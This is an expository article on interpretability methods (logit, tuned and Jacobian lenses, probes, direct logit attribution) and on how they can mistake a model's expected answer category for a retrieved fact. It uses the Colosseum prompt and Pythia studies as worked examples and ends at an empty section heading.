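# Telling an expected answer category from a retrieved answer in the intermediate layers of language models

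## What a reading of an intermediate layer can show

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. The computation runs through dozens of layers, each passing long lists of numbers to the next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their most common methods is to turn the numbers from an intermediate layer into words, in the hope that the words show how far the computation has got.

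*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" to study how models retrieve facts. Suppose a reading of layer 20 brings up "Italy". This doesn't show that the model has retrieved the Colosseum's location by that layer, because the words "is in the country of" call for a country name whatever comes before them. If layer 20 represents only the expected category, it will promote "Italy" along with other country names, such as "Spain" and "Peru".

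The *expected category* is the kind of answer the prompt calls for, as far as the model represents it. The *resolved answer* is a particular member of that category that the model has selected because of what the prompt asks about. It is easy to mistake evidence of an expected category for evidence of a resolved answer, and the mistake matters most when someone then claims that the model knows something.

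### From text to scores

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 50,257 of them, as the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020) explains in *interpreting GPT*. For each token the model keeps a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

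h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector on its way into layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer contributes. Part of the contribution comes from attention, which copies information over from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a block called an MLP, which works on one token at a time.

In the Colosseum prompt, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last token, "of". Before the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the word "of" itself, so the layers have to add any information about countries or the Colosseum. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities.

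Intermediate vectors can make sense when unembedded early because, in practice, their coordinates stay roughly the same from layer to layer. Each layer only adds to a running sum, and training favours many small changes over a few large ones. The methods below depend on this approximate consistency, but the model's design doesn't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could rotate its vector arbitrarily and the network could still compute the same thing.

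### Three lenses and a probe

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's last steps ahead of time:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Reading an intermediate layer this way is the same as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. It shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer or, as *PatchLens* (2026) puts it, what it would choose if it had to commit there. In GPT-2, the readings typically went from nonsense to "shallow guesses" with the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses. One of the original examples already shows the problem of telling an expected category from a retrieved answer. After the words "model with 175" in the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the next word is "billion", but the middle layers gave "million". That is the right kind of word, but it would be odd to say that the model had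 retrieved anything about the size of GPT-3.

Belrose and colleagues followed in 2023 with the tuned lens. They had found that the coordinates drift enough between layers to make the logit lens unreliable on several models, so they put a small trained correction in front of it:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The tuned lens has a separate matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ for each layer. Training adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the lens's output and the model's final output. Training does not use the correct answer to the prompt, so the lens learns to predict what the model will output. If it gives "Italy" at layer 12, the vector at that layer is enough to predict "Italy", but the model may not retrieve the answer until a later layer.

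The newest of the three is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It starts from the effect of a small nudge. Change the vector at layer ℓ slightly and the final-layer vectors change too, at the same token and at every later one. A matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes that effect to first order. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, over token positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

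J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

JLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The J-lens shows what this vector tends to make the model output, now or later. "Country" may rank high because the vector makes the model more likely to write that word somewhere in the next few sentences, so the percentages are not a forecast of the next token. The formula gives an average tendency over many unrelated texts. This supports a narrower claim than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes when it describes the J-lens as aiming at what the model is computing rather than what it is about to predict. An intervention is needed to find out whether the later layers use the vector that way on this particular prompt.

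A probe works differently. It is a small classifier that researchers train on intermediate vectors to predict a label of their own choosing:

ŷ = g(W h_ℓ + b)

Here W and b come from training on labelled examples, ŷ is the predicted label, and g is typically a softmax when the labels are classes. The label could be the category ("the answer is a country") or the answer itself ("Italy"), and a probe for the category gives no evidence about whether the vector encodes the answer. High accuracy shows that the information is recoverable from the vector, but later layers may never use it, as Barez and colleagues warn.

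Lenses and classifiers can give very different results at the same layer. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) gives a small example from a version of Mamba-2, a language model with a different architecture from the transformers discussed so far. At layer 3, classification of prompts by category (capitals, languages, chemical elements and so on) was already 94% accurate, while the logit lens gave fragments such as "dust" and "undle". By layer 33 the lens gave readable words such as "located", "author" and "symbol", but on the questions about capital cities the correct answer levelled off at rank three to five and never reached the top.

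### Category and member

Add up the probabilities of all country names and call the total p(country). Then

p(Italy) = p(country) × p(Italy given country)

The last term is Italy's share of the total. The identity holds exactly for any distribution over tokens because Italy is one of the countries. Names that run over several tokens need some care, since "United" begins the names of more than one country and of several things that are not countries. The difficulty is that a layer can raise the first factor without changing the second.

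Suppose, for illustration, that after layer 10 the country names together hold 2% of the probability and Italy has a tenth of that, or 0.2%. Layer 11 then adds 5 to the logit of every country and changes nothing else. Because the softmax exponentiates, each country's probability rises by a factor of e⁵, about 148, relative to every word that is not a country. The country names now hold about 75% and Italy about 7.5%. Italy's probability has risen nearly forty times, and its rank may have climbed from the hundreds to the top dozen or so, but its share among countries is still one tenth. A plot of the rank of "Italy" by layer would show a large jump at layer 11, even though that layer used no information about the Colosseum.

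Conversely, a layer might make Italy far more probable than Spain or Peru while country names as a group still have almost no probability. The ten most probable words would then include no country, even though the model had separated the right one from the rest.

Whether real models keep the two factors this separate has to be measured. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out when a feature such as "the output is about an animal" has its own direction in a model's vector space. According to Choe and colleagues' conference slides, moving along that direction should change the probability of that concept alone. They derive that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the "animal" direction, and measurements on Gemma-2B support this. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry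 in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept the pattern but treat it as approximate, and attribute it to related words appearing near each other in text. Even an approximate separation makes a rise in "Italy" ambiguous if a layer can change the probability of the category mostly by itself.

Chughtai and colleagues describe the Colosseum prompt similarly. They distinguish updates that raise the scores of many countries (Italy, Spain) from updates that raise the scores of many things related to the Colosseum (Italy, Rome). Either kind raises Italy's score, so that score alone does not show which kind has occurred.

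### Four patterns in a readout

A lens applied to the Colosseum prompt may show any of four patterns. The words in the table are made up, but similar patterns appear in published readings. The right-hand column is for the same prompt with a different landmark.

| Pattern | Top words for the Colosseum | Top words for the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Category name | country, nation, located | country, nation, located |
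| Many members together | Spain, France, Italy, China | Spain, France, Italy, China |
| Default member | Italy, Spain, France | Italy, Spain, France |
| Resolved answer | Italy, Spain, France | France, Spain, Italy |

The category's name is the easiest to interpret, but "country" is in the prompt, so its appearance may be a trace of the model having read it. It also adds nothing to p(country), since the word "country" is not a country. Gurnee and colleagues provide a clearer example. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then the intermediate result, "nine", and then the answer, "seven".

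When many members of a category rise together, the correct one is usually among them, so its high rank may not show that the model has retrieved the answer. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of words from a single family, such as animals. Within the first few items, nearly all eighty words in the family had entered the J-lens readout, including words the model had yet to read. They concluded that the model was representing the shared category by means of its members. If so, "Italy" appearing alongside many other countries may only be part of how the model represents "country". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, using the tuned lens. The letters A to D reached the top of the ranking within the first half of the network, and the choice among them came later. The evidence for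 retrieval in such a readout is therefore the correct member's lead over the others.

A default member is one that the model favours regardless of the question's subject. In the same study, on a task of labelling text as positive or negative, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average up to and including the last layer. On the multiple-choice questions, it had some bias towards "A" in the middle layers. For factual prompts, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "London" after "Adam Doe was born in". The phrase "was born in" appears with "London" often enough in the training text that the name before it hardly affects the answer.

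A default looks exactly like a resolved answer in the middle column of the table, and a little algebra shows why closer inspection of that column will not help. Write x for the subject of the prompt and c for a country. The country's logit always splits into three parts:

z_c(x) = a(x) + b_c + s_c(x)

The term a(x) is the average logit of all countries for this subject. The term b_c is country c's standing advantage, the amount by which it beats that average across many subjects. The term s_c(x) is the remainder, which is due to this country together with this subject. The shared term a(x) cancels in p(Italy given country), so that share is a better measure than the raw probability. It still depends on both b and s, though, and only their sum can be found from one prompt. Italy could hold 90% of the country probability because of the Colosseum or because the model favors Italy after any landmark.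 The entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty among the countries, would be equally low either way.

Separating b from s requires changing the subject. If "Italy" still leads for the Eiffel Tower and Machu Picchu, it is a default. The subjects also need to be varied. If most were Roman monuments, the average b would include real retrieval, and a model that retrieves the right country for each monument would look like one that defaults to "Italy".

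A study that keeps only the prompts a model answers correctly will still include defaults, because a default is likely to be a common answer and so will often be right. Saynova and colleagues checked 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a standard set, that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier work had used to locate stored facts. They judged 510 of them likely to rest on heuristics, meaning surface cues in the name or the wording. Based on popularity scores, 365 concerned facts that the model was unlikely to have memorised because they were too obscure.

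Consistency across rewordings of a question also does not show that a model retrieved its answer. The same group gave models prompts about people who do not exist, so there was no fact to retrieve. They kept the answers that ranked in the top three for at least five rewordings and that they could attribute to a single surface cue, and collected 8,352 such cases for GPT-2 XL.

Some of those cues depend on the subject, which complicates the last row of the table. "Astrid Lindgren was born in" may lead to "Sweden" because the model has stored the writer's birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. In either case, replacing the name with a Korean one changes the answer, so s_c(x) is large and the answer is not a default. Similarly, "Colosseum" looks Latin, which might be enough to make a model favor Italy. Changing the subject can therefore show that the answer depends on the subject, but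 not whether the model used a stored fact or a cue in the name.

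## Theoretical reasons why the category can come before the answer

In training text, a phrase like "is in the country of" appears with many subjects, most of which are mentioned only rarely. A model therefore gets far more practice predicting which words can follow the phrase than predicting which of them goes with a particular subject, such as the Colosseum. Experiments on artificial data show that models learn the first before the second. The way a model converts its final vector into probabilities also allows that vector to encode the category without specifying the answer.

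### Learning the relation before the subject

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied factual recall in an artificial setting small enough for proofs. It has S subjects and R relations, and each subject-relation pair has one correct answer. The answers to relation r form a set A_r with at most D members, and these sets don't overlap. If the subjects are countries and the relations are "capital" and "president", one set contains the capitals and the other the presidents. Each training sequence contains one subject and one relation among filler tokens, and the model has to give the answer at the end.

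The model stores its facts in associative memories. In the simplest case, an associative memory is a matrix that holds many input-output pairs at once:

W = Σ_x u_f(x) e_xᵀ

Here e_x is the vector for input x, and u_f(x) is the vector for the output paired with x. Multiplying W by e_x gives roughly u_f(x), because the vectors of different inputs are nearly at right angles, so the other terms almost vanish.

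With such memories, a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly in at least two ways. The first uses attention alone, which stores the sum of the corresponding answers for each relation and each subject. "Capital" then raises the scores of all capitals, "France" raises the scores of both Paris and the French president, and Paris scores highest because it gets both contributions. In the second, attention only copies the subject and the relation to the last position, where the MLP looks up the pair and returns "Paris" without raising the capitals as a group. So a model can recall facts perfectly without representing the expected category as a separate step, and whether real models have such a step is an empirical question.

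The category comes first during training, at least in a simplified model. Nichani and colleagues proved this for a single attention layer with no softmax inside it, where every token has a vector at right angles to all the others. They assumed many more subjects than relations (S of at least 8R√(2D)) and plenty of filler tokens. Under these conditions, at some point in training the weights for subjects are still close to zero and the model's output nearly matches the distribution of answers given the relation alone. If asked for the capital of France at that point, the model would give the capital of a random country.

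They also trained the simplified model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and D = 8, which makes 32 answers in all. The loss is the average of −ln p(correct answer). It started at ln 32, stayed for a while on a plateau at ln 8, and then fell to zero. To see what the model had learned at each stage, they computed a *relation-only loss*, which counts any answer of the right kind as correct:

L_rel = average of −ln Σ_(a in A_r) p(a)

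A subject-only loss does the same with the subject's four answers. The table gives all three losses, assuming a relation's eight answers are equally common.

| Stage of training | p(correct answer) | Total loss | Relation-only loss | Subject-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/32 | ln 32 ≈ 3.47 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| Plateau | 1/8 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 | 0 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

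Taking logarithms of the earlier identity p(Italy) = p(country) × p(Italy given country) shows that the total loss is the relation-only loss plus the loss from choosing within the category. The first drop in the table comes entirely from the category, and the second entirely from the choice within it. The subject-only loss doesn't change in the first drop, because the subject's answers have a total probability of one eighth both before (4 of 32) and after (1 of 8).

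The first training step already favours the relation. Training strengthens the link between a token and an answer according to how often the token appears multiplied by how much more often the answer accompanies it than the model predicts. For a relation and one of its answers, this is 1/4 × (1/8 − 1/32), or about 0.023. For a subject and one of its answers, it is 1/16 × (1/4 − 1/32), or about 0.014. With 128 subjects instead of 16, the subject's figure would fall to about 0.002 and the relation's would not change. The theorem's condition requires 128 subjects here, so the plateau can appear well outside the range the proof covers. A version with ordinary softmax attention and random token vectors also went through a stage where the relation-only loss was zero and the subject-only loss was not.

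Default members can come from the same stage. If half the subjects of a relation shared one answer, a model on the plateau would give that answer half the probability for every subject. The relation-only loss would still be zero, since it doesn't depend on how the model divides probability within the category.

### The same plateau in a larger model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar pattern in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people (64,000 by default). Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Every sentence gave the name and the type of attribute before the value, so the model could predict the value reliably only by recalling a fact about that person. For each person, they kept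 5 of the 25 sentence templates for testing, so remembering exact sentences would not help.

A model can learn how common each attribute value is without learning anything about individuals. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned only these frequencies would have a loss of ln 100, about 4.6, on the 100 possible majors and about 5.3 on the 200 universities. They call the average loss over all attributes the no-knowledge baseline. Their model reached this baseline early in training and plateaued there before it began to link people to their attributes. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. The same three phases appeared in larger models and in one that used recurrent layers instead of attention.

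The model was changing internally during the performance plateau. To show this, the researchers trained new models from scratch while imposing attention patterns taken from different points in another model's training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the early model attended to the words that gave the attribute type and neglected the name. Attention to the name then grew throughout the plateau. So the model was developing the attention patterns for retrieving the answer from the name while its output still reflected only the category.

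The two papers use the word "hallucination" differently. Nichani and colleagues apply it to the plateau, where the model gives a plausible answer without using the subject. Zucchet and colleagues apply it to overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data, and they tested the model on 16,000 such people. Soon after the plateau ended, as the model was learning about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the no-knowledge baseline. The loss rose because the model put too much probability on particular wrong values instead of spreading it over the whole list. On average, the model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on.

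Such confident errors are another reason to use made-up subjects as a control. The gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar people is an average, so it may not be conclusive in any single case.

### Training time and depth

Both results are about stages of training. Neither shows that a fully trained model goes through the same stages from its early layers to its late ones. The model in the proof has only one layer, so it has no early and late layers to compare. In the biography experiments, the plateau is a stretch of training steps, and the loss measures the output of the whole network.

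The way trained transformers seem to recall facts gives the inference some support. In the account that Zucchet and colleagues summarise, the first attention layer gathers the parts of a person's name at the name's last token. MLPs then look up facts about the person at that position, and a late attention layer carries the relevant fact to the position where the model predicts the answer. In the Colosseum prompt, the words of the relation are right next to that final position, so they could shape the prediction there before any information about the Colosseum arrives. Some attention heads are driven by the relation, which also fits this account.

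But the order may be reversed at a different token. The phrase "is in the country of" comes after "Colosseum", so in a left-to-right model it can't affect the vector at "Colosseum". If that vector already encodes something about Italy, it does so before the model has any expected category for the answer. A claim that the category comes first therefore needs to specify the token as well as the layers. Training doesn't enforce an order either, because it rewards only the final output. A model could compute the category and the answer in the same layer, as in the attention-only design, or skip the category.

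### What the softmax allows

Write h for the final vector after normalization and w_y for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token y, so that the logit of y is w_y·h. Let C be the sum of exp(w_c·h) over all countries c, and N the same sum over all other tokens. Then

p(country) = C / (C + N)

p(Italy given country) = exp(w_Italy·h) / C

Now suppose that some vector v scores all countries equally: w_c·v = β for every country, and w_y·v = 0 for every other token. Adding v to h multiplies each country's exponential by e^β and leaves the rest alone:

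p′(country) = e^β C / (e^β C + N)

p′(Italy given country) = e^β exp(w_Italy·h) / (e^β C) = exp(w_Italy·h) / C

If β is positive, p(country) rises. The factor e^β cancels in the second line, which is why Italy's share stayed at one tenth when a layer added 5 to every country's logit in the earlier example.

The choice between two countries depends on another part of h:

ln [p(Italy) / p(Spain)] = (w_Italy − w_Spain)·h

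The vector v does not help separate Italy from Spain, since (w_Italy − w_Spain)·v = β − β = 0. It is at right angles to every direction that separates one country from another. A model with such a vector can raise the category and choose the member independently, in either order.

The cancellation depends on the scores being equal, and even small differences matter. Suppose v raises the average country's score by 5, but raises Italy's by 10% more than that and Spain's by 10% less. Italy gains 5.5 and Spain 4.5, so the odds of Italy over Spain rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. An imperfect category vector can therefore produce a default member without any information about the subject.

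Normalization complicates intermediate readings. If a layer adds a large category vector before the final normalization, the whole vector gets longer and normalization scales it back down. This also shrinks the part that favoured Italy over Spain, so Italy's share can fall even though the layer added nothing that distinguishes the two.

### Category vectors in real vocabularies

Vectors like v are what Choe and colleagues looked for in real models. Their requirement that the "animal" direction change only that concept means that it must leave the relative probability of, say, mammals and birds alone. They proved that a vector can only do this if every animal word has the same product with it. In their sense, "cat" must be exactly as much an animal as "dog". Call the vector ℓ and the common product b, and choose the length of ℓ so that ℓ·ℓ is also b. Then for any animal word with vector g,

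ℓ·(g − ℓ) = b − b = 0

So the word's vector is the category's vector plus a remainder at right angles to it. By the same argument, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". Both right angles are measured after whitening, a transformation that recentres the vocabulary's vectors and rescales them to vary equally in all directions.

Choe and colleagues did not expect real models to satisfy this exactly. They tested it on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each category, they estimated ℓ from some of the words and measured the rest against it. A perfect member would score 1 and an unrelated word 0, and the averages were close to those values. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the pattern disappeared. These tests concern the output vocabulary, and the paper explicitly excludes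 the model's internal layers.

Researchers disagree about how much the right angles mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha and colleagues, 2025) applied the original code to nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found much the same geometry. It also found this geometry with random, untrained unembeddings. A simple case shows why this can happen. Take any three vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let m be their average. Then m·m = 1/3, and the product of m with each of the three is also 1/3, so each vector minus m is at right angles to m. This is true whatever words the vectors represent. Whitening pushes the vocabulary towards this arrangement, and random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

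Kiho Park, the original paper's first author, replied with further controls. The right angle disappeared when a category was paired with a random parent, so high dimension alone does not explain the result. Shuffled vectors still produced right angles when the words used to estimate the narrower category were also used for the broader one, as in the three-vector example. When the two estimates used separate words, only the real vectors kept the right angles. This answers the main objection, because it shows that real categories, unlike arbitrary lists of words, share a component that extends to words left out of the estimate. A picture of two perpendicular arrows is still weak evidence without this kind of control.

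*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) defines categories as regions of space rather than vectors. A token's region is where that token has the highest logit, and a category is the union of its members' regions. This definition is exact, but it is poorly suited to telling an expected category from a retrieved answer. Apart from ties, every point in the "country" region lies in the region of one particular country, so a vector that means "some country, not yet decided" would count as Italy or Spain, for example, depending on a tiny difference in logits.

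### Where the geometry comes from

Nava and Wyart showed in May 2026 that a clean direction for "country" in a model's vocabulary can arise from word co-occurrence, without a dedicated mechanism for categories. They scored pairs of words by how often they occur near each other, compared with chance, and found that the score falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet's hierarchy. In their example of plants and animals, the fitted curve gives "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, a score about twelve times that of "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

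The four words bird, fish, flower and tree are enough to show how this produces categories. Suppose each word has similarity a with itself, s with its sibling (bird with fish, flower with tree) and t with the other two. In the matrix of these similarities, the pattern that contrasts animals with plants has strength a + s − 2t, and the pattern that contrasts bird with fish has strength a − s. The broad contrast is therefore stronger whenever s is greater than t, meaning that siblings appear together more often than an animal word and a plant word do. Word embeddings such as word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, keep the strongest patterns first, so they encode the difference between animals and plants before the one between birds and fish.

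Nava and Wyart prove a general version of this for regular trees and confirm it in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. They then built vectors from the fitted curve, without using a language model, and repeated the test of Choe and colleagues. The remainders were again nearly perpendicular to the parent category, and the pattern did not hold when they shuffled the parents. They conclude that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their theory covers word2vec-style embeddings, and they have not extended it to transformer training.

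This weakens one argument for a dedicated category mechanism, but it isn't evidence against having one. A direction that arises from word statistics is still available to the model, and some layer may well write to it when the prompt calls for a country. Testing this requires evidence about the layers themselves. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. It maps a specific concept's vector at one layer to its broader category's vector at a later one, for names such as Babe Ruth as well as single words. But the paper distinguishes recovering or steering a category from the stronger causal test of whether an edit fits with the rest of the hierarchy.

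The shared component can also make the logits of all countries rise together when no category step has taken place. Suppose a layer retrieves the Colosseum's location and adds the vector for "Italy" to the residual stream. That vector contains the component common to all countries, so the logits of "Spain" and "Peru" will tend to rise too, though normally by less. The larger the common component is relative to the part specific to Italy, the more this retrieval would look like a step that only identifies the answer's category as "country".

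## Evidence from tracing an output score to its parts

One way to tell whether a layer has retrieved "Italy" or only added the category is to find which part of the model raised the countries' scores and which words of the prompt that part used. *Direct logit attribution* does this by splitting a token's score into the amounts that individual components contributed.

### Splitting a score

The split is possible because the final vector is a sum. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, each with its own pattern of attention to the earlier tokens. Write e for the starting vector of the last token and c_i for whatever head or MLP i added to it. Normalization divides the sum by a number σ, which depends on the whole vector. Apart from some constants, the logit of "Italy" is then

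z_Italy = (w_Italy·e)/σ + Σ_i (w_Italy·c_i)/σ

The term with c_i is component i's contribution. This is the logit lens applied to that component's output alone, rather than to the running total as in the ordinary logit lens.

A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it attended to. If α_k is its attention weight on token k, and v_k is the vector it copies from there, then

c_head = Σ_k α_k v_k

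The head's contribution to the logit of "Italy" therefore splits into one part per token, α_k (w_Italy·v_k)/σ. For the Colosseum prompt, one head in Pythia-2.8b adds 0.96 to this logit from the words "The Colosseum" and 0.30 from "is in the country of".

### Heads and MLPs in Pythia-2.8b

Chughtai and colleagues introduced this split by token to study factual recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations, and kept only those for which the correct answer had one of the ten highest logits. It usually had the highest. For each prompt they also listed two sets of attributes. The set S contains attributes associated with the subject under any relation, such as "Rome" and "ancient" for the Colosseum. The set R contains attributes that would answer the relation for some subject, such as "Albania" and "Greece". The correct answer belongs to both sets, but other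 members of each set also rank near the top of the model's output. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" comes first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

The researchers classified attention heads by where the correct answer's score came from, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. A *subject head* gets more than ten times as much of that score from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens, and a *relation head* does the reverse. The rest are *mixed heads*. The researchers call these boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

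Relation heads raise many members of R and do not favour the correct one. For the Eiffel Tower, the most important relation head raised "territory" and "countries" most, then "England", with "France" a few places lower and "Germany", "Finland" and "Italy" close behind. When the prompt asked for a capital, the relation heads raised some cities more than others, but these preferences hardly changed with the country in the prompt, which is how a default member would arise. The MLPs at the last token behave similarly. For the Eiffel Tower, their combined output ranked "Niger" first, then the beginning of "Burkina Faso", then "Georgia", and "France" was not in the top fifty.

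Subject heads raise the scores of the subject's attributes, even those irrelevant to the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball". To see what else these heads would copy, the researchers fixed each head's attention on the last token of a subject and unembedded the head's output. One head gave "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum, and another, which normally supplies sports, gave "fight". A head that supplies countries gave "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, so it seems to have treated the surname as a country's name.

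Mixed heads do both jobs. One of them is the head that adds 0.96 and 0.30 to "Italy", and "Italy" ranks first in both parts of its output. One part comes from the tokens "is in the country of", which contain nothing about the Colosseum, so earlier layers had probably already copied information about the Colosseum to them. When the researchers stopped all the relation's tokens except the last from attending to the subject, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth in that part. But for the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal, the right country stayed first in the same head, perhaps because the last token could still attend to the subject. Across 18 pairs of head and prompt, the correct answer dropped by an average of 167 places, but one pair accounts for nearly all of that, and the other 17 average a drop of nine.

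Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit (measured relative to the average token), relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered the logit. Relation heads and MLPs therefore supplied more than half of it, but their direct contributions do little to separate the correct answer from others of the same kind.

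Removing those components still makes the correct answer much less likely. On the seven prompts of the form "is in the country of", the average loss was 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 60% for the correct country. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the loss by 710%, which lowered the typical probability to below 2%. Removing the subject heads' contribution lowered it to about 17%. The relation heads mattered most even though they carried the least information about the landmark, so a component can be essential to the right answer without having retrieved anything. Without the relation heads, country names as a group presumably score lower than other words.

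### A score that rises without retrieval

The table gives made-up contributions to four logits for the Colosseum prompt. It leaves out mixed heads, which would add some of each kind.

| Component | Italy | Spain | Peru | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation heads and MLPs | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The relation heads and MLPs raise the score of "Italy" from 0 to 4 without using the Colosseum, and they raise "Spain" just as much. The subject heads then add 3 to "Italy" and nothing to "Spain", which makes "Italy" about 20 (e³) times as probable as "Spain". Neither row alone singles out "Italy", which ties with "Spain" in one and with "Rome" in the other. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern *additive*, meaning that several contributions, each raising a different set of words, add up to a clear lead for the one word they all raise.

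The heads in the first row also give "Italy" a lead of 1 over "Peru". They would do the same for Machu Picchu, so the subject heads would have to outweigh that lead for "Peru" to score higher.

Tracing the difference between two logits cancels any contribution they share. Component i contributes (w_Italy − w_Spain)·c_i/σ to the lead of "Italy" over "Spain". This contribution is 0 for the relation heads in the table and 3 for the subject heads. The difference therefore shows how the model chose between the two countries, but not how it came to output a country. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier work for this omission. On prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", those studies measured the lead of "Mary" over "John", which explained the choice of name but not why the next word would be a name.

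The heads' layers also suggest a possible order. The three leading relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues list are in layers 13, 14 and 18, the subject heads in layers 17, 17 and 21, and the mixed heads in layers 22, 23 and 26. A reading taken around layer 15 could then show the category's rise before most of the subject's contribution. But nine heads are too few to establish a sequence, and the researchers did not test for one.

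### How far the two contributions are independent

Attribution shows which tokens a head read from, but information about the subject may have reached those tokens earlier, as it did with the mixed heads. To check this for relation heads, Chughtai and colleagues copied the outputs of the top five from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another subject with the same relation. If the outputs had carried information about the subject, performance should have fallen. On average, it did not fall for sports. For countries, the log-probability did not fall either, but the correct answer's lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. The outputs of these heads are therefore almost, but not completely, independent of the subject.

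The link between the words a head attends to and the kind of information it supplies weakens in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9B, relation heads often favoured the correct answer while attending only to the relation's words. One of them raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's words to the player's name, the head went back to favouring a fixed set of sports. They concluded that the mechanisms they had identified may not hold at every scale and that larger models probably have more sophisticated ones. Someone who classified heads in such a model only by the tokens they attend to could mistake retrieved information for a category.

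Newer work also suggests that subject heads may depend on the relation more than earlier work found. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the relation redistributed attention to the subject across heads far more than changing the year did. They picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed only what those heads copied from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top answer on 52% to 67% of the prompts it had answered correctly. Removing the same contribution from random heads of similar strength changed 8% to 12%. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject clearly depended on the question.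 However, the two studies used different models, and Niwa and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, which may help the model direct its attention. If the relation does determine what the heads copy from the subject, the answer can be partly selected before it reaches the last token, and the clear division in the table no longer applies.

Studies agree more that the kind of answer affects which heads contribute. According to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), changing the answer's category altered the set of strongly contributing heads much more than changing the subject's category did. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish five relations using the outputs of individual heads just before the answer. Accuracy was about 90% in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, but fell to about 65% when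 the classifiers used only the parts that the heads had copied from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20%. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from other words. Accuracy with the subject's token alone may still be above chance because the relation affects what heads copy, or because people and places tend to come with different relations.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

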